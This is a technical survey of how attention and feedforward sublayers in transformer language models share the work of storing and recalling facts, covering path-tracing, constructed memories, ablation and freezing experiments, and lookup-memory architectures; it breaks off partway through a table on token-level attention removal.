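In this study the feedforward sublayers do more to promote the answers than they did in Pythia, but the two studies used different models and tasks. We also can't tell from the logits of three American cities alone whether a sublayer favours American cities or cities in general. At least for lists, the simple division of labour fails, because feedforward sublayers near the end of the prompt help to choose the answer, and attention changes the scores of possible answers as well as moving information.

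### How many layers does one fact need?

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process a name before a model can answer a question about it. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

They first looked for the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. They copied the vectors at the name's tokens after one layer into every later layer, so that the name received no further processing. They took the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly as the end of the path. On average this was layer 4.61 in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen, counting from 0.

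Next they tested which of the earlier layers the model could skip. They used a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". They fed Merkel's embedding directly into a later layer and gave the skipped layers the vectors for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need Merkel's vectors in those layers.

In their illustration, the path has to end by layer 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 fails, because the model answers "English". Jumping to layer 4 works, so layer 4 becomes the first step. The longest jump that works from there is to layer 8, and the search continues in this way until the name needs no more processing. To find an alternative path, the researchers repeat the search but allow jumps beyond the original end point.

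| Average | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length, including the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Most facts needed several layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single layer looks up the whole fact. Only 33.1% of Llama's main paths skipped any layers, compared with 78.6% of Qwen's.

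An alternative path existed for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative path also worked. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the models use these alternatives in normal runs. The alternatives also depend partly on the method. When the researchers gave skipped layers the most recent vectors for the correct name instead of vectors for a different name, the main paths stayed almost the same, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average.

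The last vector on a path does not always contain everything the model needs. When the later layers received only that vector, and all earlier layers had vectors for the wrong name, Llama failed on 44.5% of main paths and Qwen on 56.05%. In those cases, later tokens must also read the name at intermediate steps. In a simple version of the three-stage account, by contrast, the model finishes enriching the name before attention reads it.

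These experiments replace the input to whole layers, so they can't show which sublayer is necessary. A layer may also be essential because it joins the tokens of a name or changes the form of a vector, without storing anything about the person.

Hochman and colleagues use their results to suggest why tracing and editing disagree. If recalling a fact takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere. They have not tested this explanation. It could account for edits working at several early layers, but Hase and colleagues' edits in GPT-J also worked at layer 25 of 28. If GPT-J finishes processing a name as early as Llama does, the layer-25 edits come after the main path and must override its result.

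These paths fit Shone and Dunlap's finding that one fact usually involves many neurons.

### Building a feedforward memory

Some researchers have constructed feedforward sublayers that store chosen facts, which lets them test the memory account directly. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) represents each fact as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. A sublayer stores the fact if its output for that key has a larger dot product with that fact's value than with any other value.

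Such a memory doesn't need a separate neuron for each fact. In one of their constructions, each neuron multiplies a gate by a weighted sum of the input. Suppose the input has three coordinates, and each key has a 1 in one coordinate, a −1 in another and a 0 in the third, which gives six possible keys. Neuron 1's gate opens only if the first coordinate is positive, and its sum uses the weights (0, −5, −7).

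- For the key (1, −1, 0), the gate is 1 and the second reading is 5, so the neuron outputs 5.
- For the key (1, 0, −1), the gate is again 1, but the second reading is 7, so it outputs 7.

Neuron 1 therefore stores two numbers, and three such neurons can store six. To store vectors, Dugan and colleagues have the neurons produce a short code for each fact, which a fixed matrix expands to the full width of the stream. The expanded vector only has to match the right value better than it matches any other, so the code can be much shorter than the stream is wide. If there are K keys and V possible values, and the value vectors are reasonably well separated, the number of parameters grows in proportion to K log V, and no method can do fundamentally better. Sublayers trained by gradient descent follow the same trend but need only about one-twentieth as many parameters as this construction.

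### Swapping the memory

Dugan and colleagues tested whether a transformer would use such a memory by putting a frozen feedforward sublayer that stored facts into a one-layer transformer and training the rest. The model had to find a key among random filler tokens and give the key's value at the end. When they replaced the sublayer with one that stored different facts, without further training, the model gave the new answers more than 99% of the time. If it had memorized the facts in its attention weights, which is possible in principle, it would have kept giving the old answers.

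Four changes to the usual design were enough to make this work:

- The transformer and the feedforward sublayer used the same embeddings.
- The model had no residual connections.
- The weights of the normalisation step before the feedforward sublayer stayed fixed during training.
- The attention value and output matrices were fixed to the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged.

The second and fourth changes strongly favour the division of labour that the experiment was meant to detect. With identity matrices, attention can only average the vectors it reads, so the OV circuits cannot store facts. Without residual connections, no information can bypass the feedforward sublayer. The experiment shows that attention can learn to query a separate feedforward memory, but it does not show that ordinary training produces this arrangement.

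The swap also worked on artificial sentences about authors and their books. The model produced the new facts with more than 99% accuracy, and its loss on other tokens rose by no more than about 3%.

In a follow-up by an overlapping team, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, explained why a transformer sometimes can't use a fact that its feedforward sublayer stores. Attention rarely isolates the key perfectly, so some of the filler gets mixed in. The fact survives only if the right value wins by a large enough margin:

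margin = (output · right value) − (output · closest other value)

Noise that shifts the difference between the two scores by 0.2 can produce the wrong answer if the scores are 5.0 and 4.9, but not if they are 5.0 and 3.0. Garcia and colleagues placed trained feedforward memories of different widths after attention they had trained separately. Accuracy was poor when the memories were just wide enough to store every fact, and became high only when the smallest margin between the scores was clearly above zero.

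For keys and values that point in random directions, they proved that the smallest margin in their own construction is at least

1 − c √(F log F / (md))

F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the width of the stream, and c a constant. The second term measures interference from the other stored facts. It grows as more facts are stored and halves when m and d both double. A memory can therefore store a fact correctly but contain too many others for attention to retrieve it.

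Swapping the sublayer also edited facts effectively in these small models. When Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts, swapping scored nearly perfectly on editing, while earlier methods fell to as low as about 30%. This approach would be much harder in a large model. If a fact in Llama 3.1 8B depends on about five layers and often has an alternative path as well, replacing one feedforward sublayer would leave most of those layers unchanged.

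## Could each sublayer do the other's work?

A feedforward sublayer can't replace attention, because it has no access to other positions. But attention can do much of the feedforward sublayer's work, because a head can attend only to the current position and process it alone. Researchers study how much by constructing weights by hand, or by training models with a sublayer missing, frozen or redesigned.

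### Turning a neuron into an attention head

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that an attention head one dimension wide can exactly reproduce a neuron whose activation function is Swish. Swish is z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Their construction adds one extra token to the text, called a bias token, and a mask that lets each position attend only to itself and to the bias token. Suppose the neuron responds to direction k and writes along direction v, so that z = x · k. The head then works as follows:

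1. Its attention score is 0 for its own position and −z for the bias token.
2. The softmax gives its own position a weight of e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻ᶻ), which is σ(z).
3. Its value is z at its own position and 0 at the bias token, so the weighted average is z · σ(z).
4. The output matrix multiplies this number by v and adds the result to the stream.

If z is 2, the head puts 0.881 of its attention on its own position and writes 1.762v. If z is −1, the weight is 0.269 and the head writes −0.269v. In each case, the neuron would have written the same vector as the head.

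The head stores two vectors, like the neuron, so the number of weights hardly changes, but each layer of GPT-3 would need 49,152 heads, one for each neuron, in addition to its existing 96. The mask is also unusual. Huben and Morris show how to build it into the query and key weights instead, but for GPT-2 their formula requires a constant of about 1.6 billion, which they expect would disrupt training. Their proof covers ungated sublayers that use Swish or close approximations of other common activation functions, but not the gated sublayers in most current models. It shows that such weights are possible, but gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce them.

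### Feedforward weights as extra keys and values

In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) merged the two sublayers in a more practical way and trained the result. If a feedforward sublayer used a softmax instead of setting negative matches to zero, it would be an attention head whose keys and values are the same for every input. They therefore removed the feedforward sublayer and gave each head a list of trained key-value pairs, which they called persistent vectors. At every position, the head computes one softmax over the keys from the text and the persistent keys together, so more weight on the persistent vectors leaves less for the text.

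On Wikipedia text split into characters, a merged model with 114 million parameters scored 0.98 bits per character (lower is better), the same as the team's earlier transformer with 209 million. On a second character-level test, the merged model scored 1.08 and the earlier transformer 1.07. Both models were small by current standards, and the results don't show that the merged design would perform as well at larger scales.

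The model did poorly when the researchers removed the persistent vectors, which left a transformer without feedforward sublayers. This variant also had far fewer parameters, about 38 million in its attention matrices, so size accounts for some of the drop. The merged model worked without a separate feedforward sublayer, but it still depended on trained vectors that stay the same for every text.

One variant of the merged model strictly separated the two functions by letting half the heads attend only to the text and the other half only to persistent vectors. It performed worse than the version in which every head could attend to both, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because half of the persistent vectors went unused.

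### Memorizing with attention alone

Attention can also memorize without persistent vectors. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, studied a single attention sublayer that has to give the right next token for each of a set of token sequences. With H heads of width m and a residual stream of width d, they proved that suitable weights can memorize

Hm + d

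such associations. Twenty heads of width 10 and a stream of width 10 are therefore enough for 210. An earlier result, by Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, guaranteed at most H(m − 1) + 1, and only for texts with fewer tokens than the stream has dimensions.

Trained models did better than the guarantee. Dana and colleagues used every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50, each with its own next token. They also trained a model with one head and a feedforward sublayer, and at equal size the attention-only model memorized more. They attribute this to the feedforward sublayer being harder to train, and suggest that it would store more in a large language model, where training is less of a constraint. The experiment used only small models, so it doesn't test that prediction.

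*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives two constructions for recalling facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an answer. One uses a feedforward sublayer, and the other uses only attention. Both store the facts in the subject's embedding, which holds a block of numbers for each relation.

A simplified version shows how the feedforward construction selects an answer. Suppose Marie Curie's embedding contains the code (1, 0) for Warsaw in the birthplace block and (0, 1) for physicist in the occupation block. The relation in the question sets a flag to 1 for the block it asks about and to 0 for the other. Each number in the embedding has a neuron that computes

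max(0, number + flag − 1)

| Block | Code | Flag | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Occupation | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |

The neurons pass on only the code for "physicist". The same neurons work for every person, so they store no facts. The attention-only construction uses one head per relation, each just wide enough to carry one block. For N subjects and R relations, both versions need a residual stream with width proportional to R log N.

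Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar arrangement in small models trained on random facts. They froze a trained feedforward sublayer and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded different facts, and the model answered correctly without retraining. But in Dugan and colleagues' experiment, replacing the feedforward sublayer changed the facts. Small models can therefore store facts in their embeddings or their feedforward sublayers, depending on how researchers set them up.

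In a large model, a name is often split into several tokens, so no single embedding can hold the facts about it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the blocks might instead form in the residual stream at intermediate layers. This would fit the three-stage account of recall, but it wouldn't explain where the early layers get the facts. Geva and colleagues' ablations suggest that the facts come from the feedforward sublayers in those layers.

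### Why pure attention collapses

A theorem by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) seems to contradict these constructions. *Attention is not all you need* proves that in a network with only attention sublayers, and no feedforward sublayers or residual connections, the vectors at all positions become nearly identical as depth increases. The matrix with these vectors as rows approaches rank one, so the effect is called rank collapse.

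Each head replaces a position's vector with a weighted average of vectors from many positions, and averages differ less than the things they average. The process also speeds itself up. Once the vectors are similar, their queries are similar too, so every position attends to the text in nearly the same way and gets nearly the same average. If r measures how far the vectors are from being identical, the theorem gives a bound for each layer of the form

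r_next ≤ c · r³

where c depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. With c = 1 and r = 0.5, the difference is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

Residual connections prevent the collapse because they let the original vectors pass through every layer unchanged. Feedforward sublayers help less. In the theorem, they multiply c by the largest factor by which a sublayer can stretch the difference between two inputs, which can slow the collapse but doesn't rule it out. Normalisation has no effect on the collapse. In experiments on three standard architectures, residual connections again made the most difference.

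The theorem therefore shows how much attention depends on the residual stream, but not that attention needs feedforward sublayers. Every construction above except the theorem's own network can keep the residual stream. Huben and Morris point out that their attention-only transformer needs its residual connections, because without them it would lose the bias token's vector after one layer.

### Training with parts frozen

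These results concern what each sublayer can do. To study what each contributes when models learn, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained Llama-style transformers with some weights frozen at their random starting values. They compared a standard model with three others:

- In the first variant, the feedforward weights are frozen and attention learns normally.
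- In the second, the query and key weights are frozen. Attention still depends on the text, because the random matrices compare vectors that the rest of the model can learn to change.
- In the third, called MixiT, the attention pattern itself is a random matrix that stays the same for every text. The value and feedforward weights still learn.

Two of the tasks require attention to find something in the text. In the retrieval task, the model receives up to 30 pairs of tokens and then has to give the partner of one token. The k-hop task chains several induction steps. In "adcada", the first hop goes from the final "a" to the "d" after the previous "a", and the second goes from that "d" to the "c" after the earlier "d".

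For memorization, the model learns 262,144 random key-value pairs. Each value is one of 512 numbers, so it carries 9 bits. The researchers multiply the total number of bits by the model's accuracy and divide by the number of trained parameters.

| Measure | Standard | Feedforward frozen | Queries and keys frozen | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
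| k-hop accuracy | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Log perplexity, Wikipedia | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, educational web pages | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Random pairs memorized | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Trained parameters | 790,400 | 394,880 | 724,352 | 724,736 |
| Bits per trained parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

The paper's text and table disagree about the last row. The text gives 1.13 bits for the model with frozen queries and keys and 2.25 for the model with frozen feedforward weights. The table reverses these figures, and the last row here follows the table. The table must be right, because the paper's own formula gives 262,144 × 9 × 0.19 / 394,880, or about 1.13, for the model with frozen feedforward weights.

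The retrieval results fit the usual division of roles. Learning the feedforward weights made almost no difference, while fixing the attention pattern made the task nearly impossible. But the model still formed an induction head when its query and key weights were frozen at random values, although its accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew. The components of an induction circuit can evidently form around random matrices if the rest of the model learns to write vectors that those matrices happen to match.

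The memorization results also favor feedforward sublayers, but less clearly. Freezing them reduced memorization the most, even after allowing for the smaller number of trained parameters. Yet the model without trained feedforward weights still memorized 19% of the pairs, so other weights can store associations. Learning the attention patterns also helped, since training the queries and keys raised accuracy from 69% to 100% with only 9% more parameters. The standard model got every pair right, so its capacity might exceed 2.98 bits per parameter, and the true gap could be larger. Dong, Noci and colleagues conclude that the two sublayers cooperate in memorization, with the feedforward sublayers doing most of it.

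MixiT matched or beat the standard model on several other tasks, so not every task requires attention that adapts to the text. It added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, against 98.58% for the standard model, and classified reviews as positive or negative with 92.56% accuracy, against 90.55%. In the addition problems, matching digits are always in the same places, so a fixed attention pattern can probably bring them together. For the reviews, Dong, Noci and colleagues suggest that the overall mix of words is usually enough.

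The language-modelling comparison leaves out the model with frozen feedforward weights, so it doesn't show how much ordinary text prediction depends on learning those weights. Freezing, unlike ablation, measures how well the rest of a model can learn to make up for an untrained part, and a standard model may divide the work differently.

### Word pairs and context

If attention can memorize, something must explain why feedforward sublayers do some of the memorizing. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, propose that feedforward sublayers learn common word pairs, called distributional associations, faster than attention does. For example, "the" is a likely next word after "gave a book to", whatever came before. Predicting "Mary" instead requires in-context reasoning, which means using information from earlier in the text.

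They built a small task in which the two compete. Each text contains a trigger token several times. Half the time, the trigger comes before a target token specific to that text; otherwise it comes before a generic token that is the same in every text. The text ends with the trigger, and the model predicts the next token.

Chen and colleagues studied a trained two-layer transformer that gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, as it should. When they removed the second feedforward sublayer, the model gave the right target a probability of about 0.98. The second attention sublayer attended only to places where the target had followed the trigger, not to those where the generic token had. So attention took the target from the text, and the feedforward sublayer had learned the fixed pairing of the trigger with the generic token.

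To explain this, Chen and colleagues analysed the first training step of a simpler model with one attention sublayer and one linear feedforward sublayer, all starting at zero. The feedforward sublayer reads the last position, which always holds the trigger. Every example that ends in the generic token therefore strengthens the same link. Attention has not yet learned where to look, so it averages over the whole text, and the trigger is only a small part of that average. If N is the number of ordinary tokens, α the share of generic tokens after the trigger, and η each sublayer's learning rate, the first step raises the generic token's lead over the others by about

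feedforward: η · α

attention: η · α / N

With 65 tokens and α = 0.5, these are 0.5η and about 0.008η. The attention signal is also harder to separate from random variation between examples. The number of examples needed for a reliable signal grows roughly in proportion to N for attention, but only logarithmically for the feedforward sublayer.

Once the feedforward sublayer predicts the generic token, training attention to predict it too would improve the model's predictions less. A second theorem shows that the next update to the queries and keys shifts attention toward positions just after the trigger and, among these, toward the target over the generic token. Both theorems cover only early training steps in a very simple model, so they suggest but don't prove a cause for the pattern in trained transformers.

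In a model without feedforward sublayers, Chen and colleagues found that attention stored the generic association in its value matrix, in directions with small singular values. Removing those directions gave clean predictions when generic tokens were not too common. Attention was able to store the association, so training produced the division of roles in the model with both sublayers.

### Cutting down feedforward weights in Pythia

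Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in Pythia-1B. They used an existing method called LASER, which simplifies a weight matrix by keeping only its largest singular values, and applied it to feedforward weights. These are the model's probabilities for the word after "Madrid is located in":

| Model | "the" | "Spain" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| After LASER | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 |

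On 100 sentences from the indirect-object task, the original model assigned the correct name 2.3 times the probability of "the". After LASER, the ratio was 12.3. The deleted components had evidently been promoting common words.

This supports only part of the usual account. "The" can correctly follow "located in", and the original model already answers "Spain" if the prompt ends with "in the country of". LASER therefore changed the kind of continuation the model preferred, and may not have improved its access to the fact. Chen and colleagues also count factual recall as in-context reasoning, because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". But LASER leaves much of the feedforward computation in place, and the remaining weights may supply the link between Madrid and Spain.

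The deleted components also do something useful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LASER raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the usual eight examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.7% to 46.1% with one example but fell from 56.0% to 53.8% with eight. The loss of accuracy with eight examples suggests that the deleted weights held more than unhelpful word pairs.

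### Feedforward memory without context

Some researchers now build the division into the architecture. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, describe a design from Apple in which every feedforward sublayer receives the current token's original embedding instead of the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

x_next = x + Attention(x) + Feedforward(x₀)

where x₀ is the embedding. The feedforward output now depends only on which token is at that position, so "bank" gets the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about money. Attention does all the processing that depends on context.

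This makes the sublayer a true lookup table. After training, one can calculate its output for every token in the vocabulary, store the results outside the graphics processor's memory, and fetch them when needed. The largest model's table has about 6.3 billion entries (128,256 tokens × 24 layers × 2,048 numbers per vector), nearly eight times the number of feedforward weights it replaces.

Jaiswal and colleagues trained the following models on 50 billion tokens each. Active parameters are those that remain after the lookup table replaces the feedforward sublayers.

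| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737 million | 737 million | 19.730 | 25.491 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.933 | 27.258 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.079 | 29.976 |
| Standard | 265 million | 265 million | 23.190 | 32.220 |

At the same total size, cutting the feedforward sublayers off from context raised perplexity by about 12% on web text. Even a MemoryLLM with 1,208 million parameters did worse than a standard model with 737 million. But MemoryLLM did better than the standard design with the same number of active parameters. A table of fixed vectors can therefore do part of the feedforward sublayer's work, but not all of it.

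A hybrid version recovered most of the lost performance. It moves three eighths of each layer's feedforward parameters into a linear map that takes the residual stream as input, and leaves the rest as context-free memory. With 704 million active parameters out of about 1.2 billion, it performed almost as well as a standard model of the same total size.

To test what the memory is for, Jaiswal and colleagues multiplied its output by factors below 1. At 0.5, accuracy fell by 38.5% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that they class as recall, but by only 4.2% on Winogrande and 1.2% on BoolQ, which they class as reasoning. Two problems weaken this as evidence that the memory matters more for recall than for reasoning. Winogrande offers two choices, and the model scored only 52% before the change, so it was already close to chance. The recall group also includes LAMBADA, where the model has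 to complete a passage using its wider context. Accuracy there fell by 69.9%, which lost access to stored answers can't fully explain.

### A lookup table for phrases

DeepSeek's Engram module adds a lookup memory without taking context away from the feedforward sublayers. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from the observation that much of any text consists of fixed phrases and names. A standard transformer has to use several early layers to assemble a name from its tokens. Engram looks the phrase up instead:

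1. It takes the last few tokens and ignores differences such as capital letters.
2. A hash function, which turns any sequence into a row number, selects rows from several large tables. Different phrases sometimes share a row, and using several tables reduces the resulting errors.
3. The module compares the retrieved vector e with the residual vector h and calculates a gate between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the retrieved information by the gate, blends it with results from nearby earlier positions, and adds it to the residual stream.

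The gate is

gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(We) / √d)

where W is a learned matrix and norm rescales a vector. If a phrase means something different in the current text, the gate can close and keep the stored vector out. Attention and the mixture-of-experts feedforward sublayers then run as usual. Only the choice of rows is independent of context, which lets the system fetch them in advance. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

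Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Change with Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | +3.4 points |
| CMMLU | Knowledge, in Chinese | +4.0 |
| BBH | Reasoning | +5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Reasoning | +3.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | +3.0 |
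| MATH | Mathematics | +2.4 |

The largest gain was in reasoning, which would be surprising if the memory only supplied facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that with the lookup, the early layers no longer have to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for other computation. They also argue that the lookup frees attention from handling nearby words. Accuracy at finding several hidden items in a long text rose from 84.2% to 97.0%, which fits this explanation.

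The lookup memory replaced some of the experts. In a series of smaller models, Cheng and colleagues kept the total size fixed and varied how they divided the parameters not used on a given token between experts and lookup tables. In models of about 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 with experts alone and lowest, at 1.7109, with about 80% of these parameters in experts. With about 40% in experts, the models did no better than with experts alone, and with a smaller share they did worse.

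## How do the two roles change with depth and during training?

Every layer of a standard transformer has the same form, so the equations alone don't make layer 3's job different from layer 30's. But the design does limit what late layers can do. Each sublayer adds its output to a running sum that grows with depth, so an output of a given size changes the sum proportionally less in later layers. If every sublayer added a perpendicular vector of length 1, the tenth addition would be a third as long as the existing sum, and the hundredth about a tenth as long. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out that training can offset this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages it.

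The second limit is that what a layer writes at an earlier token can affect the final prediction only if a later attention sublayer reads it. Late layers therefore have few chances to influence other positions, and the last layer has none. Most other differences between early and late layers come from training.

### Stages of processing

In 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that BERT's layers roughly follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline. Their classifiers recognized parts of speech from the earliest layers, then sentence structure, named entities, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing. The classifiers used the output of whole layers, so the result doesn't separate the effects of attention and feedforward sublayers.

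Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that models that generate text work in four stages. They deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, and tested the altered models on a million tokens. These models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. However, deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so neighbouring layers there may not depend much on each other's output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely affected perplexity.

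| Proposed stage | What the model does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend most to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about the context | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway through and peak at about 85% of the depth |
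| Residual sharpening | Removes unneeded features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Attention outputs are large relative to feedforward outputs in the first layers, and this ratio falls in later layers, except for a rise at the end of GPT-2. In Pythia-2.8B, head 5 in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token, which fits the evidence that early layers assemble words from fragments.

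To study the third stage, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of 32 promoting and suppressing neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Groups of neurons predicted this better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. This supports the idea that such neurons work together, although predicting one ending is much easier than predicting every token, as the model must. They also caution that the stages overlap and that averages over many tokens can hide differences between them.

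### Do later layers only refine a prediction?

Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly using ten school mathematics problems. The length of the sublayer outputs relative to the residual stream stayed fairly constant in the first half of the model, then dropped sharply, most of all for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

To see which layers build on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's output changed:

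change = length of (normal output − output after skipping) / length of normal output

Skipping a layer in the second half affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one, but had much less effect on what later layers wrote. The late layers therefore seem to make useful adjustments that depend little on each other. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens. The design alone would make this effect shrink with depth, but it doesn't explain why the drop came near the middle. The logit lens prediction began to approach the final one at about the same depth.

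Csordás and colleagues found no increase in the use of deep layers on harder problems, which would be expected if models solved problems step by step across layers. They compared 20 problems at each difficulty level of a mathematics test and 20 questions for each number of reasoning steps in a factual test. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters also underuse their depth, including versions trained for reasoning.

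Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so these results don't show that transformers can't use depth this way. A linear map can also miss a small but important computation, because it is scored on how well it predicts the whole vector.

### Removing attention and feedforward sublayers

In He, Sun and colleagues (2024), *What Matters in Transformers?*, the researchers removed the two kinds of sublayer separately. They scored each one by how much it turned the residual vector:

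importance = 1 − cosine similarity (stream before, stream after)

They then removed the sublayers with the lowest scores, without retraining. They usually started with those in deep layers, though not the very last layers. The table gives average scores on eight tests of short questions with a fixed set of answers.

| Model | Sublayers removed | Intact model | Attention removed | Feedforward removed |
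|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 8 of 40 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 of 80 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32 of 80 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 55.7 |

Removing eight feedforward sublayers takes out more weights than removing eight attention sublayers, but that imbalance is too small to explain the difference in scores. Llama 2 13B still scored 66.1 without 16 of its attention sublayers, which is higher than its score without eight feedforward sublayers.

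*Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It* reports a similar result, with an average loss of 0.9% after removing a third of the attention sublayers from Llama 2 13B. On a smaller set of tests, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 67.6 to 65.8 without 12 of its 32 attention sublayers, but to 55.4 without 16. Short test questions rarely require a model to find a detail in a long document, the task most damaged by losing retrieval heads.

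Researchers disagree about why so much attention is dispensable. In *GatePrune*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) propose that deeper attention sublayers learn to suppress their own outputs during training. He, Sun and colleagues think attention is inherently redundant. They examined checkpoints of MAP-Neo-7B taken every 500 billion training tokens and found that attention scored low at every one, while the feedforward scores gradually rose. Attention could still have learned to suppress its outputs before the first checkpoint. However, a later version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, also found redundant attention in models with random weights, which favours the view that the redundancy is inherent.

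Averaging is one reason an untrained head might have little effect. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only a tenth as long as each of them, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over unrelated values writes a short vector. A low importance score therefore may not reflect anything the model learned about depth.

The depth pattern may also be specific to language models. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024, *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner*) found that in the image model DeiT-B, the attention sublayers with the least information, as measured by entropy, were the early ones.

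### Which tasks still need late attention?

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, chose sublayers by depth alone, which avoids selecting those that already have little effect. They studied four 32-layer models. In one experiment, they froze the vectors at all earlier tokens after a chosen layer, so later attention sublayers could still read those vectors, but the vectors no longer changed. When the models answered questions about capital cities, freezing these vectors throughout the top half of the layers made almost no difference.

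In another experiment, they replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" in "What is the capital of Italy?" The models answered "Paris" if the swap was early enough, but still "Rome" if it was in the top third of the layers, because by then the information had already left the country's position. This fits the finding that Llama 3.1 8B usually needs to process a name in only its first few layers to recall a fact about it.

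Skipping attention in the upper layers was often harmless for capitals, but not for arithmetic. On sums such as 1 + 2 + 3, it reduced Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, to chance in every case. Freezing the earlier tokens' vectors halfway through the model had little effect on the same sums, so late attention sublayers evidently still have to read the numbers, but the vectors they read no longer need updating. Results also varied between models. When the answer was in a given paragraph, Mistral 7B tolerated freezing only in its last two layers or so, while Llama 2 7B tolerated it from layer 20.

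### Switching off attention token by token

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa look at individual tokens instead of average accuracy. They use Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers numbered from 0. Their main experiment removes attention outputs at every position except the last, starting from a chosen layer, and leaves the feedforward sublayers running.

One prompt is "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". The model predicts the next token at every position, so the researchers can measure how the intervention affects each prediction. The table gives the entropy of two of these predictions in nats. Higher entropy means the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

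| Attention removed from layer | After "recognition" | After "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| Not removed | 2.07 | 4.66 |
| 1 | 9.84 | 3.65 |
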